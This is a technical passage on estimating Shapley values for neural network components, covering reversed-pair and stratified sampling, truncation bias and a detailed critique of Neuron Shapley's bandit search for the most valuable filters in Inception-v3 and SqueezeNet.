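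Pairing each order with its reverse can also increase the variance. Suppose a network scores 1 if at least two of its three components are intact and 0 otherwise. In every order, the second component added contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Reversing the order leaves the same component in the middle, so the second walk repeats the result of the first and $\rho_i=1$. The variance is then twice that of the same number of independent walks. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) states that reversal reduces the variance of a component's estimate exactly when the covariance between its two contributions is negative.

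Reversed pairs have mostly done well in other applications. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) divided a linear regression's performance among its input variables and found that reversed pairs often converged more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data. They gained little on poorly conditioned data, where some variables are nearly combinations of others. This resembles redundancy among many components, for which the calculation above also predicts a small gain. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing methods on boosted decision trees, for which a fast exact algorithm gives the true Shapley values. On all six datasets, which had 8 to 107 input features, reversed pairs had the lowest error for a given number of marginal contributions.

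Reversal takes no extra computation per walk, so it is a sensible default. Because the two walks in a pair are dependent, a researcher should calculate the standard error from the pair averages, treating each average as a single observation. Reversal also works as described only with complete walks. If every walk stops halfway, each component is measured in only one of the two orders and nothing cancels.

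### Stratifying by coalition size

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so it is the average of $n$ means, one for each size from 0 to $n-1$. In a random sample of walks, a component may by chance arrive early more often than late. Stratified sampling prevents this by drawing a fixed number of coalitions of each size. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the average variance within a size and the variance of the means between sizes, and drawing equally from every size removes the second part.

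In the small game, A always adds 1/2 to the empty coalition and nothing to the coalition of E and B. Its contribution varies only at size 1, where it depends on whether E or B is already present. The average variance within a size is 1/48, compared with 1/16 overall, so sampling each size equally removes two thirds of the variance. The best allocation samples each size in proportion to its standard deviation, which here reduces the variance to one ninth of that of plain sampling. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that the best allocation never has a higher variance than plain sampling with the same number of marginal contributions.

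Stratifying by coalition size helps less in larger networks. If A and B are a redundant pair among 144 heads, it is quite uncertain at most coalition sizes whether B is already present. Sampling every size equally then removes only 34% of A's variance, and the best allocation removes 39%. Pairing each permutation with its reverse would still remove all of it. Stratification doesn't help at all if the mean and variance of a component's contribution are the same at every size.

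The best allocation also depends on standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. Maleki and colleagues avoid needing them by assuming that a coalition's score lies between two multiples of its size. The possible range of a contribution then grows with the size $k$ of the coalition, so they draw samples in proportion to $(k+1)^{2/3}$. This rule doesn't suit a network's accuracy, which has the same possible range at every coalition size.

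Their argument that the rule gives a tighter error bound also has a mistake. One step uses $\sum_k(k+1)$ as an upper bound on $\left(\sum_k(k+1)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$, although the first expression is smaller (3 versus 4.16 for two players). Correcting this adds a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the stratified bound looser than the plain one for large $n$. The separate proof that stratification lowers variance is unaffected.

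In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017), Castro and colleagues used the best allocation of samples across strata and reported gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. But sampling coalitions separately for each component and size loses the saving from permutation walks, because each marginal contribution takes two evaluations instead of about one. The variance must fall by more than half to make up for this, so the average gain isn't enough if the reported gains compare equal numbers of marginal contributions.

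The method also requires a minimum number of samples. Mitchell and colleagues put it at $2n^2$ marginal contributions, two for every component at every size, and had to leave the method out for their datasets with 90 and 107 features. For 144 heads the minimum is 41,472 marginal contributions, which take about as many evaluations as 570 complete walks. For the filters of Inception-v3 it is 593 million. A researcher can keep the saving in evaluations by taking one random order and all $n$ of its rotations, which puts every component in every position once. However, a complete set takes $n$ walks, and their results are not independent.

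### Well-spread permutations

Pairing each order with its reverse spreads out the sampled orders two at a time, and Mitchell and colleagues extend this idea to larger sets. They represent each order as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, using the positions of the components as coordinates. An order and its reverse lie at opposite points on the sphere, and similar orders lie close together.

The orthogonal method draws $n-1$ random directions at right angles to one another, adds the opposite of each, and turns all $2(n-1)$ into orders by sorting their coordinates. Each order on its own is still uniformly random, so the estimate remains unbiased. A second method spreads points over the sphere with a Sobol sequence, a standard way to cover a space evenly. Kernel herding builds the set one order at a time, choosing the candidate least similar to those already in it. Sequential Bayesian quadrature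 also chooses orders one at a time, but gives them unequal weights.

On the decision trees for all six datasets, the orthogonal method performed about as well as reversed pairs with few samples and better with many. Sobol sequences did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on datasets with 8 or 10 features but did worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 or 107. Small neural networks trained on the same datasets gave similar results.

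Mitchell and colleagues also measured the discrepancy of each method's orders, which is lower when the orders are spread more evenly. The error of an estimate is at most the discrepancy multiplied by a measure of how much the component's contribution varies from order to order.

| Components | Permutations | Reversed pairs | Orthogonal | Sobol | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
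| 50 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

The largest improvement is for 10 components, but it has no practical use there because evaluating all 1,024 coalitions takes fewer evaluations than 1,000 walks. For 200 components, which is closer to the number of heads in a small transformer, the best method improves on reversed pairs by 3% with 100 walks and 15% with 1,000. These percentages apply to a limit on the error, and the actual error may improve by more or less.

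The experiment closest to valuing network components used ResNet50, an image classifier. The players were 256 tiles of the input image, with missing tiles blacked out. Each estimate used 100 walks, or 25,700 evaluations. Sobol sequences had the lowest estimated error on all eight images tested. The orthogonal method, herding and Bayesian quadrature did not clearly improve on reversed pairs. A full orthogonal set for 256 players has 510 orders, so 100 walks may have been too few to reveal that method's advantage. Generating the Sobol orders took 0.05 seconds, while running the network took about 40 seconds.

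Well-spread sets make the error harder to measure, because all the walks in a set depend on each other. Estimating a standard error requires several independently drawn sets, and Mitchell and colleagues ran each method 25 times to do this. For 144 heads, one full orthogonal set takes 286 walks, so a researcher who can run only that many has a single observation from which to estimate the error. The same number of walks, drawn as independent reversed pairs, gives 143 observations.

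## Cutting permutations short

For about nine tenths of a complete permutation walk through Inception-v3, the network is missing so many filters that it barely works. Truncation stops the walk early and either treats the remaining marginal contributions as zero or leaves them unsampled. Permutation sampling with such a stopping rule is called truncated Monte Carlo. Each walk requires less computation, but truncation adds a bias that complete walks don't have.

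### Three stopping rules

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied truncation to Data Shapley, a game whose players are training examples instead of parts of a network. A coalition's score is the test performance of a model trained on those examples alone, so every evaluation requires training a model. Each walk starts with no examples and adds them one at a time. An extra example usually changes the score less as the training set grows, a justification *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) repeats. The walk therefore stops once the score is within a chosen tolerance of $V(N)$, and the remaining examples get zero for that walk. Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the noise in $V$, which they measure by scoring the same model on random resamples of the test set.

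In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou start from the intact network and remove filters in a random order. The reverse of a random order is also random, so removing filters instead of adding them doesn't change the expected values. They stop when accuracy falls below a floor, at which point they consider the network dead, and give the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that permutation.

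Held and Yang also start from the intact network, but they stop each walk once fewer than half of the heads remain. By counting heads, they avoid choosing a new accuracy threshold for each dataset.

Data Shapley's tolerance skips large coalitions, while the two network rules skip small ones. The contributions Data Shapley skips in each walk add up to less than the tolerance, which limits the lost credit. An accuracy floor gives such a limit only if it is close to $V(\emptyset)$, and a rule based on the number of heads gives none.

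Even with a tolerance, the estimates for individual players can have large errors. Suppose two helpful players each add 1 to the score and a harmful player subtracts 1, regardless of order, so that $V(N)=1$. A walk that begins with a helpful player reaches 1 immediately and stops. Only the third of walks that begin with the harmful player record its effect, so its estimate is −1/3 instead of −1. The helpful players each get 2/3 instead of 1, although the total is still correct. The tolerance rule is therefore a poor choice for finding harmful heads.

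Ghorbani and Zou compared their Data Shapley estimates with exact values for logistic regression models trained on 4 to 14 synthetic data points, and found correlations between 98.4% and 99.5%. With larger synthetic datasets, they stopped every walk after a fixed fraction of the points. When they stopped after 25%, the values had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete walks, and they concluded that the bias from truncation can be negligible. But both correlations would stay the same if truncation halved every value, and a rank correlation of 0.8 allows considerable reordering.

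### How much computation truncation saves

The case for a floor in image networks comes from removal curves, which plot accuracy against the number of filters removed. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from two networks in 100 random orders each. Inception-v3 stopped working after losing about 10% of its filters, and SqueezeNet after losing about 20%. Stopping a walk at that point cuts the number of removals from 17,216 to about 1,700 in Inception-v3 and from 2,976 to about 600 in SqueezeNet, so the walk takes roughly a tenth of the computation in Inception-v3 and a fifth in SqueezeNet.

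A shorter walk also measures fewer filters, so each evaluation still yields only about one marginal contribution. Truncation saves evaluations by counting the skipped contributions as zeros. Most of the 3,000 walks through Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 removals, so a typical filter had at most about 260 real measurements, and the other entries in its average were assumed to be zero. If the skipped contributions really are zero, the same number of evaluations allows about 11 times as many walks, and the standard error falls by a factor of about 3.4.

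*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses a performance floor when choosing which filters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, to freeze before the network learns its next task. Its algorithm updates a filter's average only when the coalition scores above the floor, so it leaves skipped contributions out of the average instead of counting them as zeros. The algorithm builds each coalition up from nothing and has to evaluate it to find out whether its score is above the floor. As printed, it therefore takes about as many evaluations as a complete walk, although Vahedifar and colleagues report a reduction of close to an order of magnitude. A walk that starts from the intact network avoids this problem because it can stop at the first score below the floor and assume that removing more filters won't bring the score back up.

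Transformers may not fail as early as the image networks did. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* reports a head-zeroing experiment on StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 720 to 1,920 heads. Performance declined gradually under random removal but collapsed when the researchers removed too many of the heads with extreme scores. A permutation walk removes heads at random, so the gradual decline is the relevant result. With a gradual decline, a low floor stops the walk late and saves little computation, while a high floor stops it when the remaining heads still have much to contribute.

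### Credit that no component receives

Let $T$ be the coalition that remains when a walk stops. The recorded contributions telescope to $V(N)-V(T)$, whereas a complete walk would give $V(N)-V(\emptyset)$. If the skipped contributions count as zero, the estimates therefore fall short of the true total by

$$\sum_i\phi_i-\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]=\mathbb{E}[V(T)]-V(\emptyset)$$

No component is credited with the drop from the stopping point to the fully ablated network. The bias in a component's estimate is the negative of its average skipped contribution over all walks, counting zero for the walks that reached it.

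The size of the shortfall depends on the floor. Ghorbani and Zou give two floors for Inception-v3, 20% in their list of parameters and 10% in their appendix on truncation. The list gives 60% for SqueezeNet, which has only two classes, so its accuracy would hardly ever fall to 10%. The table assumes that each walk stops just below the floor, because removing one filter usually changes accuracy very little.

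| Network and floor | $V(N)$ | $V(\emptyset)$ | Credit to share | Credit lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, 20% | 74% | 0.1% | 73.9 points | 19.9 points | 27% |
| Inception-v3, 10% | 74% | 0.1% | 73.9 points | 9.9 points | 13% |
| SqueezeNet, 60%, if ablated network predicts the larger class | 98% | 60% | 38 points | about 0 | about 0% |
| SqueezeNet, 60%, if ablated network predicts the smaller class | 98% | 40% | 58 points | 20 points | 34% |

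Both SqueezeNet cases are plausible. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in order of value, the network's accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40%, which suggests that damaged versions can end up predicting only the larger class or only the smaller one. A network that always predicts the larger class scores 60% on average, which equals the floor. It may score slightly more or less on a particular sample of images, so whether the walk stops there depends on chance.

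A large total loss can still be small for each filter. If the 19.9 points were spread evenly over 17,216 filters, each would lose about 0.0012 points, a ninth of the tolerance that Ghorbani and Zou use to separate the top 100 filters from the rest, and the ranking wouldn't change. Their truncated estimates for SqueezeNet had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain Monte Carlo sampling, so truncation probably didn't reorder its filters much. But SqueezeNet may be the network that loses almost no credit, so this is weak evidence about Inception-v3. The bias is more serious if most of the lost credit belongs to a few components.

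### A redundant pair among many heads

The small game from earlier, with E worth 1/2 and the redundant pair A and B worth 1/4 each, shows which components lose the most when walks are cut short. Suppose these three are among many inert heads, which never change the score, and each walk stops once half of the heads have been removed. Each of the three is then removed before the walk stops with probability 1/2, almost independently of the others.

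Removing E always lowers the score by 1/2, but only half of the walks remove it. If skipped contributions count as zero, E's estimate is 1/4. Removing A lowers the score by 1/2 only if B has already been removed. A and B must therefore both be in the first half of the order, which has probability 1/4, and B must come before A, which halves the probability to 1/8. A's estimate is $\frac12\times\frac18=\frac1{16}$. E's estimate is therefore four times A's, although its true value is only twice A's.

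Leaving the skipped contributions out of the average doesn't correct the ratio. Each head's total is then divided by the number of walks that reached that head, which is half of all walks for every head, so both estimates double. E gets its correct value of 1/2, but A gets 1/8, half its correct value.

An accuracy floor has a similar effect. If the walk stops when the score falls below 0.6, it ends as soon as either job fails, and the head removed at that moment gets all the recorded credit. The last two rows of the table show the values calculated from all six possible orders.

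| Stopping rule | Skipped contributions | E | A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true values) | none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 to 1 |
| Half of the heads removed | count as zero | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4 to 1 |
| Half of the heads removed | left out | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 to 1 |
| Score below 0.6 | count as zero | 1/3 | 1/12 | 4 to 1 |
| Score below 0.6 | left out | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 to 1 |

More substitutes or an earlier stop make the error larger. Suppose $k$ interchangeable heads can each do the same job, and each walk stops after removing a fraction $t$ of all heads. Removing one of the $k$ lowers performance only if the other $k-1$ have already been removed. Counting skipped contributions as zero multiplies the head's true value by $t^k$, and leaving them out of the average multiplies it by $t^{k-1}$. With ten such heads and a stop at half, the factors are 1/1,024 and 1/512. If the walk stops after a tenth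 of the heads, roughly where Inception-v3 fails, the error is large even for a pair, and E appears to be worth 20 times as much as A.

Truncation can also overvalue components. Two heads that score 1 together and 0 otherwise each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If each walk stops halfway and the skipped contributions are left out of the average, each head's estimate is 3/4, because a head removed in the first half is more likely to have its partner still present. The two estimates add up to 1.5, although the total score is 1.

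Sampling more truncated walks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the bias. When walks stop at half and skipped contributions count as zero, A's recorded contribution has a standard deviation of 0.165, compared with 0.25 for complete walks. After 100 truncated walks, A's estimate would be around 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.095, far below the true value of 0.25. Two complete walks give a more accurate estimate than any number of truncated ones, because their typical error for A is 0.18, slightly less than the truncation bias of 0.19.

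Other methods also accept some bias. *ShaplEIG* (2026), which fits a statistical model to the scores and chooses which coalitions to evaluate next, describes trading some bias for lower variance as common in Shapley estimation. Its estimator is biased but consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as evaluations accumulate, whereas truncation with a fixed stopping rule does not.

*ShaplEIG* also describes how to remove the bias from selecting coalitions, by choosing them at random with known probabilities and reweighting the results. The same principle works for truncation. If a random tenth of the walks continue to the end, and their contributions after the stopping point count ten times, the estimate becomes unbiased. In Inception-v3, continuing one walk in twenty would add only about 50% to the number of evaluations. The method suits networks in which the skipped contributions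 are close to zero. In the small game with a stop at half, continuing one walk in ten gives A a variance 14.5 times that of complete walks, so completing every walk would be better.

### Truncation as a different target

All of this counts as error only if the aim is to estimate the Shapley value. A half-ablated network may be the wrong place to measure importance, and Held and Yang deliberately biased their estimates away from such networks.

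The result is a well-defined quantity if the skipped contributions are left out. Let $\bar\Delta_i(s)$ be component $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of size $s$. The Shapley value averages this over every size from 0 to $n-1$, while Held and Yang's rule averages it over the larger sizes only:

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{n-h}\sum_{s=h}^{n-1}\bar\Delta_i(s)$$

For 144 heads, $h$ is 71. This average satisfies the symmetry, dummy player and additivity axioms but not efficiency, so the values no longer add up to the network's score. Held and Yang write that truncation "stops sampling" the remaining contributions, which fits this formula. Counting those contributions as zero would multiply every value by about one half without changing the ranking or the signs.

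As $h$ rises towards $n-1$, $\psi_i$ approaches the drop in score from removing one component from the intact network. For A that drop is zero, so the earlier a walk stops, the more $\psi_i$ understates the contribution of components that others can replace, which is the problem Shapley values were meant to fix. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Someone who plans to remove a few harmful heads needs to know their effect in a nearly intact network, where A is dispensable. A head that helps small coalitions but harms large ones could have a positive Shapley value and a negative $\psi_i$, and $\psi_i$ would be the better guide for this purpose. Someone who plans to remove half of the heads, or wants to know which ones perform the same function, needs the smaller coalitions too.

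Held and Yang's pruning results give this choice some support. With 44% of the heads left, pruning by their ranking gave accuracy 15.1 points higher than pruning by a ranking from plain Monte Carlo sampling. But their method combined truncation with a bandit search, so the gain may have come from lower variance rather than the change of target.

An accuracy floor is harder to defend in this way. With a floor, whether a coalition counts depends on its score, so the additivity axiom fails, and a component's value on a set of images is no longer the average of its values on the individual images. Changing the floor, or rescaling the score without moving the floor, also changes which coalitions count. Ghorbani and Zou present their floor as an approximation to the Shapley value, so the credit it leaves out is bias by their own standard.

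## Neuron Shapley's bandit search for the top filters

Truncation shortens each permutation walk, but the walk still measures every filter it reaches before it stops. Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to find the 100 most valuable filters, which doesn't require a precise value for all 17,216. Their algorithm, Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley (TMAB-Shapley), therefore stops sampling a filter once its estimate is clearly inside or outside the top 100.

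Bandit search is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and decides after each pull which one to try next. In top-k identification, the gambler tries only to find the $k$ machines with the highest averages, regardless of winnings or losses along the way. Here, each filter is a machine, and one pull measures its marginal contribution in a random order of the filters, so its average payout is its Shapley value. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses the same correspondence to find a model's most important input features.

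### The algorithm

The active set contains the filters that the algorithm is still sampling. At first it contains all of them. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random order and evaluate the intact network.
2. Remove the filters in that order. Record the change in accuracy for each active filter, and remove the inactive ones without recording anything.
3. When accuracy falls below the floor, give the remaining active filters a contribution of zero for this walk.
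4. Update each active filter's running mean and variance, and put an empirical Bernstein interval around the mean.
5. Take the $k$-th largest mean as the threshold. A filter is active in the next walk if the threshold lies inside its interval, more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ from either end.

The search ends when the active set is empty. The table shows step 5 for four filters with $k=2$, ignoring the tolerance. The threshold is 0.030, the second-largest mean.

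| Filter | Mean | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.062 | inactive, in the top two |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.040 | active |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.012 to 0.032 | active |
| 4 | 0.001 | −0.004 to 0.006 | inactive, outside the top two |

A filter can return to the active set because step 5 rechecks every filter after each walk. If more samples lowered filter 2's mean to 0.005, filter 3 would set the threshold at 0.022, and filter 2 would stay active only if its interval still included 0.022.

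A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the loop always ends, and the tolerance ensures that it does. The filter in $k$-th place sets the threshold, so the threshold is always at the centre of that filter's interval. That filter would stay active forever without the tolerance $\varepsilon$, but it stops being active when the half-width of its interval falls to $\varepsilon$.

If every interval contains its filter's true value when the search ends, each chosen filter has a true value of at least the threshold minus $\varepsilon$, and each excluded filter has a true value of at most the threshold plus $\varepsilon$. An excluded filter's true value can therefore exceed a chosen filter's by at most $2\varepsilon$. Because of truncation, "true value" here means the average with skipped contributions counted as zero, which can differ from the Shapley value.

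### The saving in samples

Ghorbani and Zou compared TMAB-Shapley with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, using $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05. Plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit search took fewer than 10,000 for most filters, but many more for a small group with values close to the 100th largest. On average, it used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. The two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988 and an $R^2$ of 0.975.

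The plain method's 100,000 samples say more about the confidence bound than about noise in the network. The bound comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. After $t$ samples, its range term is

$$\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

where $R$ is the width of the range of possible contributions. Ghorbani and Zou set $R=1$. At $\delta=0.05$, the range term alone takes about 86,000 samples to fall to 0.0001, even for a filter that never changes the accuracy. A filter whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.0016 would need 100,000 samples under the full bound and only about 1,000 under the normal approximation. Ghorbani and Zou themselves took the close agreement between the two methods as a sign that the Bernstein bounds are pessimistic.

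The range term also largely determines how long the bandit search samples each filter. If a filter's mean is a distance $g$ from the threshold, the search can stop sampling it only when its half-width is at most $g+\varepsilon$, which takes at least $8.6/(g+\varepsilon)$ samples. An average of 8.7% of 86,000 samples corresponds to a distance of about 0.001. Most SqueezeNet filters have values near zero, so this would put the 100th-largest value at roughly 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

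The correlations cover all 2,976 filters, so they would remain high even if the two methods disagreed about several filters near rank 100. They are good evidence that the estimates that take less computation have little extra noise overall, but weaker evidence that the search found the right 100 filters.

### Fewer samples, but not as few evaluations

Ghorbani and Zou convert the 8.7% into about 11 times fewer forward passes. This assumes that every sample takes the same number of evaluations, which is true only while neighbouring filters in the walk are both active and so share a score. If the sixth filter in an order is active but the fifth is not, measuring the sixth filter's contribution takes two evaluations, one after five removals and another after six.

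The printed algorithm leaves this step unclear, because it assigns a new score only when it removes an active filter. If the last score carried over, the next active filter's measured contribution would include the effect of removing every inactive filter in between. The released script that performs the walks, *cb_run.py*, avoids this error by evaluating the network again before removing an active filter that follows an inactive one.

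If a fraction $a$ of the filters is active, an active filter follows an inactive one with probability $1-a$, so each sample takes $2-a$ evaluations on average. A walk therefore takes $a(2-a)$ times as many evaluations as one with every filter active.

| Share of filters active | Samples, relative to a full walk | Evaluations, relative to a full walk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
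| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% |

The reduction in evaluations on SqueezeNet therefore depends on when the filters left the active set. If nearly all of them left together, most samples came from walks in which every filter was active, and the evaluations also fell to about 8.7%. If the active share had been 8.7% throughout, the evaluations would have fallen only to 16.6%. The reduction was thus between 6-fold and 11-fold, before any further reduction from truncation. Most filters left before 10,000 samples, which suggests a figure towards the upper end.

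### What the top filters do

Ghorbani and Zou searched for the top 100 of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters using half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, then tested the result on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Early layers, which detect simple features such as colours and stripes, contained more of the top 100 than later layers did.

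This is strong evidence that the search found filters the network depends on, because the search did not use the test images and the effect is far too large to be sampling noise. But the network is already close to failure without the top 20, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the filters ranked 80th or 100th belong on the list.

The Neuron Shapley paper also searched for filters that matter to a single class, with recall (the share of that class's images that the network recognizes) as the score. It excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the rest sharply reduced recall for each of the four classes shown, including zebras and dumbbells, while overall accuracy stayed intact. Removing filters chosen by weight size, by response size or by the drop in performance when each was deleted alone had less effect. These searches used 25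 images per class and tested on another 25, so one image changes the measured recall by four percentage points.

Two further experiments used the values to repair a network without retraining it. The SqueezeNet gender classifier was right on only 54.7% of the Black women in PPB, a set of face photographs balanced by gender and race. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on half of PPB as the score and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy rose to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% overall, while accuracy on the original face data fell slightly. A search for harmful filters should reverse the sign of the score, because strongly negative filters are otherwise far from the 100th-largest value and leave the active set after few samples.

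The second repair was meant to protect Inception-v3 from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. The score was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-valued filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the repaired network is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows which filters are missing. Attacks built on other networks, without access to this one, became 37% less successful on average. This result is more useful than the drop to 0.1%, which was measured on images designed for the unrepaired network.

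### Could the search have finished?

The Inception-v3 run lasted 3,000 walks and can't have converged by the algorithm's own stopping rule, although Ghorbani and Zou say it did. With their settings for this network, $\delta=0.1$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the filter in 100th place leaves the active set only when its half-width falls to 0.0001. The range term alone keeps the half-width above that level until about 69,900 walks, since each walk provides at most one sample per filter.

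After 3,000 samples the range term is still 0.0023. Only filters with values at least 0.0022 above or below the threshold, which is the 100th-largest value, could have dropped out of sampling by then. Whether these included ordinary filters, which have values near zero, depends on the threshold. The table shows the earliest a filter with a value of zero could drop out, ignoring the variance term.

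| 100th-largest value | Least total value of the top 100 | Earliest exit of a filter worth zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0054 | 54 points | 1,270 walks |
| 0.003 | 30 points | 2,250 walks |
| 0.002 | 20 points | 3,330 walks |
| 0.001 | 10 points | 6,360 walks |

The first row is an extreme case because walks that stop at 20% accuracy distribute about 54 percentage points of credit. The 100th-largest value can therefore exceed 0.0054 only if negative values elsewhere offset the excess. Even in this extreme case, near-zero filters would have stayed active for more than 40% of the run. If the top 100 values totaled less than about 22 points, no filter with a value of zero could have become inactive.

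Ghorbani and Zou argue that the search is efficient because only a few filters matter and the rest have values near zero. This sparsity helps only when $k$ is close to the number of important filters. With about 30 important filters and $k=100$, the threshold may be so close to zero that thousands of filters are hard to separate from it.

The released code differs from the paper. The script that maintains the active set, *cb_aggregate.py*, uses $\delta=0.2$ and has no tolerance. Its threshold is the 101st-largest mean instead of the 100th. The filter that supplies the threshold can never leave the active set, so the script stops when one filter is left. With these settings, the range term after 3,000 samples is 0.0018. The script could finish by then only if every other filter's mean differed from the 101st by at least that much, which would put the 100th and 102nd at least 0.0036 apart.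 Such a gap is unlikely among 17,216 filters, so the published run probably ended after a chosen number of walks.

Parallel computing delays the updates further. Ghorbani and Zou instruct users to run many copies of the walk script alongside the one that updates the active set. Each copy saves its results only every ten walks. If the 100 machines they used ran at similar speeds, the first results would arrive after about 1,000 walks in total. A 3,000-walk run would usefully update the active set about twice, after 1,000 and 2,000 walks. At the first update, the range term would still be 0.0054 even with $\delta=0.2$, so hardly any near-zero filter could leave the active set. If the published run used these settings, the bandit rule saved at most about a third of the samples on Inception-v3.

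The paper's description leaves open whether the two scores in each marginal contribution come from the same images, which affects the noise. In the code they do, because *cb_run.py* draws 128 images once per walk and uses them for every evaluation in it. It also stores a zero for each active filter that the walk doesn't reach, and the aggregating script counts these zeros as samples. Counting only real measurements, about 260 for a typical filter, would raise the range term to 0.027 at $\delta=0.1$.

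### The width of the range and the meaning of δ

$R$ should be 2, as in the earlier comparison of bounds, because removing a filter can change accuracy by anything from −1 to 1. Ghorbani and Zou use $R=1$, noting that removal can't lower or raise accuracy by more than 100%. Maurer and Pontil prove their bound for values between 0 and 1, and rescaling it to the wider interval doubles the range term. For the adversarial experiment, $R$ should be 4, because the score itself can run from −1 to 1, so changes in it can run from −2 to 2.

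No single filter is likely to change accuracy by close to 100%, so even $R=1$ is probably too wide. A smaller value would greatly shorten the search, but it needs a justification. One option is to clip every contribution to between −0.1 and 0.1, which makes $R=0.2$ valid but adds a bias wherever a contribution falls outside that range.

The failure probability $\delta$ has three further problems:

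- Maurer and Pontil's theorem limits the error in one direction only. An interval with two ends needs the bound twice.
- It applies to one filter. If each of 17,216 intervals may fail with probability 0.1, the theorem allows an average of about 1,700 failures at any moment. Maurer and Pontil's version for many simultaneous intervals divides $\delta$ by their number.
- It applies to a sample size fixed in advance, whereas the search checks its intervals repeatedly and acts as soon as one excludes the threshold. Repeated checks give a misleading run of samples more chances to end the sampling of a filter.

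Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same problem in website experiments, where analysts monitor results continuously but use intervals designed for a single look. They construct intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, and report that these can be less than twice as wide as ordinary normal intervals. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses a simpler correction, which gives each of $m$ machines a failure probability of $\delta/(2mt^2)$ at time $t$. These probabilities sum to less than $\delta$ over all machines and times.

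The table shows the Inception-v3 search with the corrections applied cumulatively from top to bottom. The last row uses the simpler correction, with $t$ as the number of samples.

| Interval | Range term after 3,000 walks | Walks until it falls to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| As published, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.1$ | 0.0023 | 69,900 |
| With $R=2$ | 0.0047 | 139,800 |
| Valid at both ends and for all 17,216 filters | 0.021 | 627,000 |
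| Valid at every check | 0.047 | 2.0 million |

With all the corrections, a 3,000-walk run could separate only filters whose values differ from the threshold by nearly five percentage points of accuracy, and there may be no such filters. The published top 100 therefore has no statistical guarantee. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper also objected to the lack of a guarantee and pointed to existing work on pure exploration in bandits. Algorithms from that field include such corrections. For example, the methods compared in *The Simulator* (2017) stop when the intervals of the top $k$ no longer overlap with those of the rest, and most of these methods divide the failure probability among all the machines.

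The estimates are probably much more accurate than these bounds imply. A filter that changes 1% of the network's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, has contributions with a standard deviation of about 0.009 on a shared batch, as calculated earlier. With 260 real measurements and 2,740 zeros, the standard error of their mean is about 0.00005, roughly one fiftieth of the published range term. Sampling noise this small wouldn't put a worthless filter among the top 20, though it could easily reorder filters near rank 100.

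Vahedifar and colleagues reuse the active-set rule but replace the Bernstein bound with a normal critical value, so their intervals have no range term. These intervals shrink much faster, but they are unsafe when skipped contributions are recorded as zeros. Each walk through Inception-v3 reaches about 9% of the filters, so about 16% are still unmeasured after 20 walks. The recorded mean and variance of these filters are both zero, so their normal intervals have no width and they leave the active set. The range term in the Bernstein bound keeps such filters in the active set.

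### Neuron conductance and the cost of the search

Ghorbani and Zou compare their method with neuron conductance, which they considered the best gradient-based measure of a neuron's importance. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that changes the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image and adds up the effect of each pixel on the output. Conductance, as *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines it, is the part of this effect that passes through a given neuron. Neuron Shapley did better in all four comparisons:

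| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Recall for carousels after removing 10 and 20 filters | 20% and 8% | 64% and 40% |
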